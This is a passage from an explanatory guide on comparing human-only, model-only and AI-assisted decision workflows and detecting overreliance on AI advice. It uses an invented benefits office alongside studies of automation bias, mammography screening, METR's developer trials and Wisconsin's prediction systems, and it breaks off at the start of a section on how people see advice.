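# Comparing human-only, model-only and combined decision workflows, and detecting overreliance on AI

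## The three workflows and the errors of overreliance

Many institutions that make large numbers of decisions, such as benefits offices, hospitals and banks, now give their staff advice from an AI system. To find out whether the advice helps, an evaluator compares three workflows for making the same decisions. In the human-only workflow, people decide without AI, and in the model-only workflow, the AI decides alone. In the combined workflow, people decide after seeing the AI's advice or working with it. The evaluator also has to find out whether people in the combined workflow still judge cases for themselves or have started accepting whatever the AI recommends.

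The running example is an invented benefits office that must grant or refuse each of 1,000 claims. Caseworkers using the files alone get 800 right. An AI model reading the same files gets 860 right. When caseworkers see the model's recommendation beside each file before deciding, they get 840 right.

Suppose for now that the office knows the correct answer to every claim, because a panel of senior adjudicators has reviewed each file without seeing anyone's decision. The panel's answers are the ground truth, the standard for judging whether a decision is right or wrong. Real offices rarely have answers this complete and reliable, because panels disagree and only some claims are appealed.

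A supplier selling this model would quote its 86% accuracy, and the figure would be honest. But the office plans to use the model as an adviser, and caseworkers can ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Here they do both:

| | Caseworker follows the advice | Caseworker rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 800 | 60 | 860 |
| Advice wrong | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

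The combined score is 840, which is the model's 860 minus the 60 claims where a caseworker overruled correct advice, plus the 40 where a caseworker overruled wrong advice. This calculation works because a claim has only two possible answers. With three or more, a person can reject wrong advice and choose another wrong answer. The model's accuracy does not determine the 60 or the 40, which depend on the caseworkers, the screen, the time pressure and the files. In principle, caseworkers using an 86% accurate model could get any combined score from 0 to 1,000.

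The office has achieved augmentation, because its combined workflow gets 40 more claims right than its human-only one. It has not achieved synergy, which would require the combined workflow to beat the better of the other two. The model alone would have got 20 more claims right than the combined workflow, and published experiments show the same pattern on average, as a later section on comparing the three results explains. The office may still have good reasons to keep caseworkers in charge. The law may require a human decision, or the model's mistakes may do more damage than the caseworkers'. But the office should know that its decisions are less accurate than the model's would be alone.

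All of this assumes that 800 fairly represents how the office performed before. If a supervisor used to recheck every refusal, the comparison should include those checks. The institutional baseline is the performance of the whole earlier process, including its second checks, rules and existing tools.

### Relying too much and too little

Reliance is the observable use of AI advice in a decision, whereas trust is an attitude that a questionnaire might measure. A caseworker can distrust the model and still follow it because the queue is long or because disagreeing means filling in a form. To learn how the advice affects decisions, an evaluator therefore has to examine the decisions themselves.

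Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice. The office has 100 cases of overreliance and 60 of underreliance. The caseworkers would have got some of those 100 claims wrong without help, and a later section describes the case-by-case methods needed to separate them out.

Both terms depend on hindsight. A caseworker who has only the model's recommendation and its 86% record can do no better than follow the advice every time, which produces 140 cases of overreliance without any lapse of judgement. The number of times people accept wrong advice is grounds for criticizing them only if they had evidence that could have exposed the errors, so a good test of overreliance needs to supply such evidence.

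Researchers mostly study underreliance as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. People often forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a human adviser's, even when the algorithm makes fewer. Some also feel more exposed when they act on a machine's advice, since a machine can't share the blame. But the findings are mixed, and in some experiments people prefer the algorithm's advice to a human's. An office therefore can't assume that its staff will rely on AI too little or too much, and the same staff may do both. The invented caseworkers, for example, overrule correct advice on 60 claims and accept wrong advice on 100.

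### Automation bias

Concern about people deferring to machines predates current AI. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied how pilots and students used automated cockpit aids. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses the term for errors that people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". More loosely, automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong automated instruction, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the automation did not flag it.

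The best-known example of a commission error comes from a simulator study described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Pilots flew with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alerting system announced a false fire, nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. Yet when asked separately, they said they would respond to such an alert by reducing the engine's power to idle, not by shutting it down. Interviews alone would therefore have missed the error. Blind faith in the computer is one explanation. Aviation Today also suggests self-doubt, since pilots who have not been following events closely may doubt their own understanding of the situation before they doubt the machine.

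The clearest evidence of errors of omission comes from the laboratory. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students at a simulated cockpit display. The students had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick and press buttons in response to 100 events, when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right, so the evidence needed to catch every failure was on the screen.

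Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The averages that Skitka reports allow a breakdown:

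| | With the aid | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 12 events where the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 | −6.19 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

People working alone responded correctly to nearly all of the 12 events on which the aid failed, while people using the aid responded correctly to fewer than half. The aid still raised the total number of correct responses because it was usually right. Per event, it added about 0.13 of a correct response when it worked and subtracted about 0.52 when it failed. At those rates, the advantage would vanish once the aid failed on roughly one event in five, assuming people treated a worse aid the same way, which they may well not. An evaluator who looked only at the total would have found an improvement and missed the new errors.

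The same experiment shows that trust in an aid and reliance on it can differ greatly. The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Those who made more errors also tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task. This is consistent with people handing over the job of checking, however accurate they believe the machine to be.

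The participants were students earning course credit, with one hand on a joystick and seconds to respond. A caseworker has a file and several minutes, so the error rates can't be assumed to hold in a benefits office, but the same two kinds of error can occur there. A caseworker makes an error of commission by refusing a claim because the model flags undeclared income, when the payslips in the file show that the claimant declared it. An error of omission would be granting a claim without noticing that a residence document is missing, when the model did not flag the claim.

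Automation bias overlaps with automation complacency, and writers often conflate them. Complacency is a failure of attention in which people monitor an automated system too little, usually because it has been reliable, and so detect its malfunctions less well than they would if they did the work by hand. Automation bias concerns how much weight people give the machine's suggestion when they decide. Many omission errors fit both descriptions, and some researchers treat the two as aspects of one phenomenon. The distinction matters most for commission errors. A caseworker may never open the payslips, which looks like complacency, but may also read them and discount them because they contradict the model's suggestion, or look at them without noticing the contradiction. Only the first of these failures could be detected from a log of which documents people opened.

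### Warning people about it

In a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka tested whether telling people about the bias reduces it. Students with ordinary training, who were told they could check the aid's instructions, followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Students who were explicitly told about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them followed 2.59, which is still more than two in five. The warning had no measurable effect on omission errors. Neither a second crew member nor an on-screen prompt to verify reduced either kind of error, which is a concern for any office that relies on a second person to catch mistakes.

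The human-oversight article of the EU AI Act nonetheless requires that high-risk AI systems be supplied in a form that lets human overseers "remain aware" of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*, current wording). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. They object that the duty falls on the system's provider, although some of the causes lie in the organisation that uses it. The duty does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems already in service whose design does not change significantly.

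### Bainbridge's ironies

Warnings and prompts target a person's attention in the moment. About a decade before the cockpit experiments, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where operators had gone from controlling equipment by hand to supervising automatic controls. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and the operator must do the rest, watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

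Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may have become a novice again. People also have to step in when something has already gone wrong, and the work then demands more skill than usual. Knowledge, too, is harder to recall when it is rarely used. People acquire it by acting and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for that experience.

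Monitoring a system is also difficult. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments, put the limit of effective visual attention at about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, because a person can copy down readings without taking them in. The institution also installs the system because it outperforms its people, then asks those people to check it. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because if the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person cannot retrace its decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

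For the benefits office that verdict is too strong. A checker can be less accurate overall than the thing it checks, as long as it is right on some of the cases the other gets wrong and has some idea which cases those are. The hypothetical caseworkers are less accurate than the model but still catch 40 of its 140 mistakes. They also have time to reread a file, unlike a plant operator in an emergency. But they are not good at telling the model's wrong decisions from its right ones, since they overrule it on 100 claims and are right on only 40.

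The argument about practice fits the office better. Suppose the office later lets the model settle routine claims and sends caseworkers only the difficult ones, such as a disputed address or self-employed earnings that change every month. Caseworkers would face the hardest claims without the regular practice that taught them what an ordinary claim looks like. Some might resist, as operators did at an automated plant Bainbridge knew of. They switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present, and Bainbridge connected this with how much skill matters to the people who have it. An evaluator might record that as underreliance, but the operators were also getting practice they didn't get under the official arrangement.

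Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The caseworkers who caught those 40 mistakes learned the job by deciding claims without a model. A trial run in the first year of a new system likewise tests people who trained under the old one. A later section examines the evidence on whether unaided judgement declines once a model is in use.

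## Measuring the institution's existing process first

In most institutions, several people handle a decision before it is final. When caseworkers in the benefits office refuse claims, a supervisor rereads the files and reverses some of the refusals, and claimants can still appeal. The office's trial left out the supervisors, so its scores don't show whether the model would improve on the office's existing process.

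To find out, the office takes a different set of 1,000 claims, all closed in the year before the model arrived. A panel of senior adjudicators works out the right answer to each. The files hold both the caseworker's first decision and the final decision after the supervisor's check, so the office can score both. It then runs the model on the same files. Finally, caseworkers and supervisors who have never seen these claims decide them again with the model's advice on the screen. The claims happen to be slightly easier than those in the trial, so the scores are a little higher:

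| Workflow | Correct out of 1,000 | Eligible claims refused | Ineligible claims granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker alone | 820 | 110 | 70 |
| Existing process, with supervisor checks | 880 | 40 | 80 |
| Model alone | 870 | 75 | 55 |
| Existing process with AI advice | 890 | 55 | 55 |

Accuracy is 88% with the existing supervisors and 89% when AI advice is added. The difference is 1 point, or ten claims in 1,000, and chance alone could easily produce a gap that small (the next section covers sample size). Some of it may also come from extra care, since the 88% reflects ordinary working days and the 89% comes from a rerun in which people knew they were taking part in a test. A supplier could truthfully report a gain of 7 points by comparing the 89% with the 82% achieved without AI or supervisors, but 6 of those points come from the supervisors.

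The weak baseline is just as misleading about the model on its own. The model does 1 point worse than the existing process, but it beats a lone caseworker by 5 points, which makes letting it decide look like a good idea.

Supervisors reread only the 390 refusals. They reversed 70 of the 110 that were wrong and 10 that were right. With AI advice, the office makes 10 fewer errors in total, granting 25 fewer ineligible claims but refusing 15 more eligible ones. Perhaps supervisors overturn fewer refusals when the model agrees with the caseworker. Whether the office should call this an improvement depends on how much worse it is to leave an eligible family without money than to pay an ineligible one.

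### What belongs in the baseline

Much of the research on algorithms in government compares a machine with an official who exercises free judgement. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual* (2022) argues that American social services mostly don't work that way. Officials who ration housing vouchers, for example, decide in advance which attributes earn priority, divide continuous measures such as income into bands, and write rules that use those bands to order the queue. An algorithm for the waiting list would replace those rules, so an experiment in which officials rank applicants by intuition would compare it with a process that no housing agency uses. *A Baseline that Matters* therefore uses the existing rules as the benchmark for machine-learned rankings.

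The MASAI breast screening trial is a good example of using the right comparator. It randomised 105,934 women either to standard practice in the Swedish programme, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading supported by AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot cancers.

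The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This is a more demanding test than counting the cancers found at screening, because some of the extra cancers that a sensitive reader finds would never have done any harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Under the protocol, AI-supported reading would count as no worse if the data ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just under that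 limit. Because the data are compatible with a third fewer interval cancers and also with nearly a fifth more, the trial supports the claim that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this outcome but does not establish whether it is better.

The other results favour the AI more clearly. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44.2% less reading work. For a programme short of radiologists, that reduction could justify using the AI even if accuracy had stayed the same. The reduction was measurable because the comparison workflow included the second reader, whose time the AI mostly saves.

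The stronger the existing process, the smaller the difference a study has to detect and the larger the sample it needs. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the interim analysis of MASAI's first 80,033 participants. Cancer detection was 6.1 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance even with a sample that large.

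The appropriate baseline may differ between countries. In the Korean screening programme studied in AI-STREAM, one radiologist reads each mammogram, and AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. That gain is relevant to Korea, but a Swedish hospital can't use it to predict its own because it already has a second reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools these results with those of a third trial but advises against using the pooled figure, because the trials addressed different questions.

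In the MASAI trial, AI decided which examinations got a second reader. The trial had no group in which a simpler rule, such as one based on age or breast density, made that decision, so it can't show how much of the reduction in reading work required AI.

### Measuring before the model arrives

Once an office has started using its model, turning it off for a month won't reliably show how the old process performed, because working with the model has changed its staff. They may have lost practice, forgotten where to look things up, or come to resent doing by hand what the software does in seconds.

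The AI evaluation organisation METR ran into this problem with software developers. In its first experiment, in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

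METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and over 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks assigned to the no-AI group, and one finished none of them.

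Suppose ten tasks would each take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the other seven. The true saving is 15%. If developers keep those three tasks out of the experiment, the researchers will measure no saving, however carefully they randomise the rest.

In METR's raw data, returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers this weak evidence and thinks it probably understates the speedup, because the missing people and tasks are those AI helps most. Some developers stayed away because they did not want to work without AI, but METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. METR is considering giving developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from choosing what to submit, but the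 tasks would no longer be their real work. It is also considering assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but would put off even more of the people who dislike working without AI.

A benefits office has more control than METR did, because managers assign the claims and caseworkers can't submit only the ones they like. Staff could still rush the no-AI claims or put them off. They could also paste a file into a public chatbot, and some may already be doing so before the office buys an AI tool. The evaluator should ask staff about this without threatening anyone's job, because a baseline that includes unofficial AI use still measures the existing process, but not a human-only one.

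If the model is already running, the office can still preserve part of the baseline. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, proposed that agencies reserve a random set of cases for manual decision, which they call prospective benchmarking. Those cases measure how people perform now, after using the model, which may be worse than they performed before it. The practice works best when an agency starts it on the model's first day.

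### Mapping, sampling and auditing

The evaluator starts by mapping how the office handles each kind of claim: who decides, what information they have, who can change the decision, and where a claim can drop out because the claimant withdraws it or misses a deadline. The written procedure is a poor guide to this, so it helps to sit with the staff for a few days. An evaluator might learn that everyone takes difficult residence cases to one experienced colleague, whose help isn't recorded in any file. If the office later moves that colleague to another team because the AI is handling residence cases, it will unknowingly lose a check on those decisions.

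Next comes a random sample of closed claims, drawn from all final decisions over a period long enough to include the busy months. Appeals are a tempting shortcut because someone has already reviewed them. But nobody appeals against receiving money, so appeals would never reveal the 80 ineligible claims that the office granted, and those are two thirds of the existing process's 120 errors. An office that especially wants to understand its refusals can sample more of them, as long as it weights the results back to the true mix. Here 31% of final decisions are refusals, of which 87.1% are right, and 69% are grants, of which 88.4% are right:

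0.31 × 87.1% + 0.69 × 88.4% = 88.0%

The auditors who judge these claims shouldn't know what the office decided. Someone who sees a colleague's refusal before reading the payslips will tend to read them as grounds for refusal. So a clerk removes the decision letter, the caseworker's notes and the supervisor's initials. The clerk also removes any document that arrived after the decision, because the caseworker couldn't have considered it. Two auditors then decide each claim separately, and a third settles disagreements. The office should publish how often the first two disagreed. If they disagree on one claim in ten, the law or the evidence is unclear in many cases, and readers shouldn't give much weight to a 1-point difference between workflows.

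Public agencies can measure their existing processes. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US tax agency, the IRS, came to audit its telephone help line. In the late 1970s Congress's auditors put test questions to the line and found about 87% of the answers correct, but only 79% for the harder questions that staff passed to specialists. The IRS disputed the auditors' methods for years and in 1988 built its own test system, which the auditors confirmed was reliable. It now reviews a random sample of recorded calls, and for 2023 it reported that 91.4% of answers on tax law and 89.2% of those about taxpayers' accounts were accurate.

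That baseline was useful when the IRS tried automation. In 1989 the agency piloted software that led staff through the questions to ask a caller, and preliminary results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. But the auditors noticed that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all, which the baseline could not show. The budget office refused further money until the agency had done more testing.

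### Making the figures comparable

During the pandemic, Wisconsin's unemployment agency used a machine-learning tool on claims that staff had put on hold because they couldn't immediately verify eligibility. The tool could release the hold and pay the claim, or leave it for a person. An official said it had learned from four million past decisions and "made no mistakes", but state auditors reported weekly projected error rates for the tool between 5.5% and 26.8%. The federal quality measure for unemployment decisions showed errors in 29% to 33% of cases, but it also counts procedural faults, such as an inadequate explanation to the claimant, and covers more than holds. Ho and colleagues conclude that the relation between the two figures is unclear, so comparing them doesn't show whether the tool made fewer errors than staff.

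The tool's developers had also calculated its error rate during design by comparing its predictions with staff decisions. That rate measures agreement with the existing process, so any case where the tool was right and the caseworker was wrong would have counted as an error by the tool. An independent audit of the same claims, with one definition of error for people and software, would have avoided both problems.

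Human scores also depend heavily on the conditions of the test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer questions about images from ten benchmarks used to test AI models. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse and 6 beat those who took their time. One benchmark, which involves finding small details in large images, had a published human score of almost 99%. On a sample of its questions, the participants never scored above 61%, perhaps because they could not zoom in. A caseworker in the benefits office who can't telephone the claimant during a test is at a similar disadvantage, so a score of 82% on that test would understate how well caseworkers do on an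 ordinary day.

Evaluators of AI models often don't report these conditions. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduced image-question benchmarks and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit. Readers can't tell from such reports whether the human studies were careful.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires reports with a human baseline to state the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. Reports should also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between their test and the model's. Evaluators who have no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer some other point of reference. Most of this also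 applies to an office measuring its existing process. The office should add the date of the measurement, the mix of claims and every check that a decision went through.

Besides accuracy, the office needs to record the minutes that caseworkers and supervisors spend on each claim, the number of days a claimant waits, and the cost of correcting mistakes. It also needs to know how much accuracy varies between caseworkers. An average of 82% could come from caseworkers who all score near 82%, or from a group that ranges from 70% to 94%. In the second case, the office might gain more from training its weakest caseworkers than from any software. Ordinary records aren't enough to compare caseworkers, because managers may give the hardest claims to the best people. It is better to have several caseworkers decide the same 50 or so files and see how often they disagree.

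### Adding a cheap improvement

Even a well-measured existing process may not be the best alternative to AI. The office could also spend its money on a checklist, a simple rule or another reader, so the evaluator should compare AI with at least one such improvement as well. Supervisors in the benefits office, for example, recheck refusals but never grants, where most of the remaining errors are. A one-line change to the procedures could have them also recheck any grant that involved self-employed earnings. If that fixed ten more errors than it created, it would match the whole gain from AI advice.

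From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which predicted each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors could use the labels to decide whom to help. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 eighth-grade students who had both a prediction and a known outcome. The system ranked students well. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group.

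Good predictions don't guarantee that more students graduate. Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of a label by comparing students just above and just below the cut-off score the system used to assign it. These students are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would probably come from the label and whatever help followed it. Being labelled high risk instead of moderate risk raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, which includes both a valuable benefit and no benefit.

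Perdomo and colleagues then tested whether they could choose students using less data. They trained one model on everything available, including each student's test scores and attendance, and another on facts about schools and districts alone. They used each model to select the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk. Of the students selected, 61% graduated on time when the model used all the data, compared with 68% when it used only school and district data.

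The individual data produced clearly better predictions, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that using them would not change the number of graduates. In their test set of about 40,000 students, the individual-based and school-based lists each contain about 4,400 names. If help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless that chance is already close to 100%, helping everyone on either list would produce about 220 extra graduates. This assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which nobody has shown. Help might do more for the students least likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues suspect it would do more for those on the school-based list, because they have better attendance and test scores and so are closer to graduating.

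A serious drawback of the school-based method is that it gives every student in the same environment the same score, so it misses students who are struggling in good schools. About 10% of students in the test set were missing from the school-based list even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. The school-based method needs no data about individual students, but it still uses machine learning, and Perdomo and colleagues used the same kind of algorithm for both models. The finding also depends on how unequal Wisconsin's schools are. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts.

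Neither method can show how well counsellors chose students before 2012, because the cut-off analysis compares labels within the system and both lists come from models. The state also kept no systematic record of what schools did in response to the scores, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). A small study in 2011 of which students counsellors were helping, and how those students fared, would have given the state a baseline for later comparisons.

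### Cost and bad processes

Measuring the existing process takes time that a struggling office may not have. If two auditors spend half an hour each on 1,000 files, the audit alone takes 1,000 hours, or about seven months of one person's work. Critics can also fairly ask why AI should have to pass a test that the people it assists never had to take. Ho and colleagues take this worry seriously. If an agency has to evaluate new tools but never its existing practices, the easiest option is to keep those practices, however badly they work.

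Their answer is to match the effort to the stakes. Software that turns paper forms into text may need only an accuracy test and occasional spot checks, while a system that decides claims by itself needs field experiments and continuous monitoring. They would also allow an agency to measure its baseline during a pilot if it doesn't already have one. This is sensible for a small pilot, where most staff have not yet used the tool, but METR's experience suggests that delaying the measurement gets riskier with every month of general use. A rough audit of 200 claims before the launch may be more useful than a thorough one a year later, even though the rough audit could detect only large differences.

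A strong baseline includes every check the institution really makes. If those checks work badly, the baseline will score low and be easy to beat, so the fear that a strong baseline protects a bad process is partly mistaken. In 2023, US states handled nearly half of their denials of food assistance improperly or without adequate notice, according to federal figures reported by Ho and colleagues. An AI system could make many mistakes and still improve on that, and measuring the existing process would let an agency prove it.

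A baseline can still entrench bad practice if the office's own habits define the right answer. Suppose caseworkers have always refused students with part-time jobs, although the law allows such claims. If the auditors share the habit, they will mark a model wrong for following the law. The office can guard against this by including outside auditors, such as a tribunal judge or a welfare adviser, and by giving them the law to apply instead of the office manual.

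An accuracy score also doesn't measure delay. For much of 2020, more than a third of US applicants for unemployment insurance waited over a month for their money. If the benefits office takes six weeks to decide a claim and the model could decide it the same day, letting the model decide alone would shorten everyone's wait by six weeks but add ten errors overall per 1,000 claims. It would also refuse 35 more eligible people, so the office would need an appeals process fast enough to correct those refusals before the rent is due.

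## Designing the comparison: arms, assignment and sample size

The benefits office measured its 88% accuracy on ordinary working days and its 89% accuracy with AI advice in a test. To find out whether the advice itself improves decisions, the office has to run the workflows side by side and randomly assign claims or staff to each. Researchers call each workflow an arm.

### Which arms to run

The office needs three arms: its existing process, including supervisors; the same process with AI advice; and the model alone. A fourth arm takes little extra work and is often informative. In it, caseworkers and the model assess each claim without access to each other's results, and a formula combines their answers.

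The merged arm helps explain why caseworkers who see the model's advice might do worse than the model alone. If the merged arm's formula beats the model, caseworkers have useful information that the model lacks, and the problem is how they use its advice. If even a good formula can't beat the model, caseworkers probably have little to add on these claims.

A formula for combining human and model judgments works better with probabilities than with yes-or-no answers. When a caseworker would grant a claim and the model would refuse it, a yes-or-no rule has to pick one answer, and if the model is more accurate, always picking its answer is the same as the model-only workflow. A rule could instead treat the two directions differently, for example by refusing only when both refuse. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes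 a system that checks scans for a missing brain structure. For junior clinicians, the final score was 0.7 times the AI's probability plus 0.3 times the clinician's confidence. For senior clinicians, the weights were equal, and merging raised their accuracy from 96.8% to 98.1%. An evaluator should set such weights on cases outside the test set, because trying ten weightings on the test cases and keeping the best will probably produce an improvement that is partly luck.

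Another option is to divide the cases between AI and clinicians. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team gave AI assistance to radiologists reading chest X-rays and saw no average gain in accuracy. Rajpurkar proposed that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, with AI advice only when they are unsure.

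Every arm that needs staff leaves fewer claims for the others. Only two of the four arms take up staff time, because the model can run on every claim in the experiment at little cost and the formula can reuse decisions from the existing-process arm.

### What to randomise

The simplest choice is to randomise claims. A computer assigns each incoming claim to a workflow, and every caseworker handles some of each kind, so differences in skill between caseworkers largely cancel out. But habits can spill over from one arm into another. A caseworker who has repeatedly seen the model flag undeclared income may start looking for it in claims that come without advice, which shrinks the measured benefit. If working with advice makes people careless when they have none, the measured benefit will be too large.

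Random assignment can also divide a caseworker's claims unevenly between workflows. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) randomly assigned 260 simulated consultations to be held with or without an AI assistant. One of the 13 physicians had the assistant in 15 of 20 consultations, and another had it in only 7. An office can prevent this by dividing each caseworker's claims into small batches and assigning half of each batch to each workflow.

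If the office randomises caseworkers instead, each one either always has the advice or never does. Caseworkers then can't carry habits from one arm to the other, although colleagues will still swap tips. Supervisors are a bigger problem, since one supervisor may recheck claims from both groups. Randomising whole teams, each with its own supervisor, avoids this. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial of two ways of consulting GPT-4, randomised by session, so all the physicians on a call (at most five) consulted it the same way.

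Assigning whole offices to each arm separates the arms even better, but there are rarely enough offices. If an agency gives the model to three of its six offices, there are only 20 ways to choose the three. Even if the model made no difference, the chosen offices would have the three highest or three lowest averages one time in ten. A comparison of office averages therefore can't meet the usual one-in-twenty standard of significance, however large the model's effect.

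Larger organisations have more options for designing a comparison. ReachMD's *Generative AI Decision Support in Kenyan Primary Care Trial* (2026) describes a trial across 16 primary care facilities that randomised clusters instead of individual patients. The AI tool improved documentation and treatment plans but did not significantly change how often treatment failed within 14 days.

An agency that intends to give every office the model can randomise the start dates. Managers like this because nobody misses out. But later months contain more AI use, which makes the effect of the model hard to separate from other changes over time, such as a new eligibility rule or the winter rush. The analysis therefore has to compare offices with and without the model in the same month. Staff in the waiting offices may also start using AI early.

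In a crossover, each caseworker spends one period with the advice and another without it, and half of them start with the advice. If both periods use the same files, a washout period between them gives people time to forget the answers. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* used a weaker design, in which 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases unaided and then the same 40 with a model's suggestions later the same day. Some of any improvement could come from seeing the cases a second time, and the design had no group that diagnosed them twice without AI.

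After a few weeks, people may have forgotten a file but not unlearned what they learned from the model or regained a lost skill. A crossover therefore suits short tests better than studies of how months of AI use change people. Another solution is to have different people decide the same cases. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) had two general cardiologists assess each of 107 real patients' records, one with help from Google's experimental medical system AMIE and one without.

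### Keeping the model-only arm fair

Evaluators can easily inflate the model's results by accident. If a researcher retypes a crooked scan of a payslip or summarises a rambling letter, the model-only arm measures the researcher's work as well as the model's. The model should receive each file as it would arrive in practice.

People may also have information that the model lacks. In the trial of AMIE, cardiologists could look at raw scans and heart tracings, while AMIE had only the written reports, without the dates of the tests. For one patient, AMIE concluded that two measurements of heart function conflicted and one must be wrong, but both were right because the patient had been treated between the tests. If the office wants to compare judgement, it should give caseworkers and the model the same file. If it wants to compare workflows it could actually run, it should let caseworkers telephone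 the claimant and not give the model notes of the call.

The office should freeze the model's version for the whole experiment and write its prompts beforehand, using claims that are not in the test. It also needs to check that the supplier did not train the model on the test claims. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the evaluator should fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them, including any in which the model returns nothing usable. In a real model-only workflow, a person would handle the claims that got no usable answer, so the cost should include that person's time.

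Differences in answer format between arms can also bias the comparison. Everett and colleagues asked clinicians for three next steps, but their AI system gave seven and did not rank them. The scorers counted only the first three, which may have underrated the AI.

### When people see the advice

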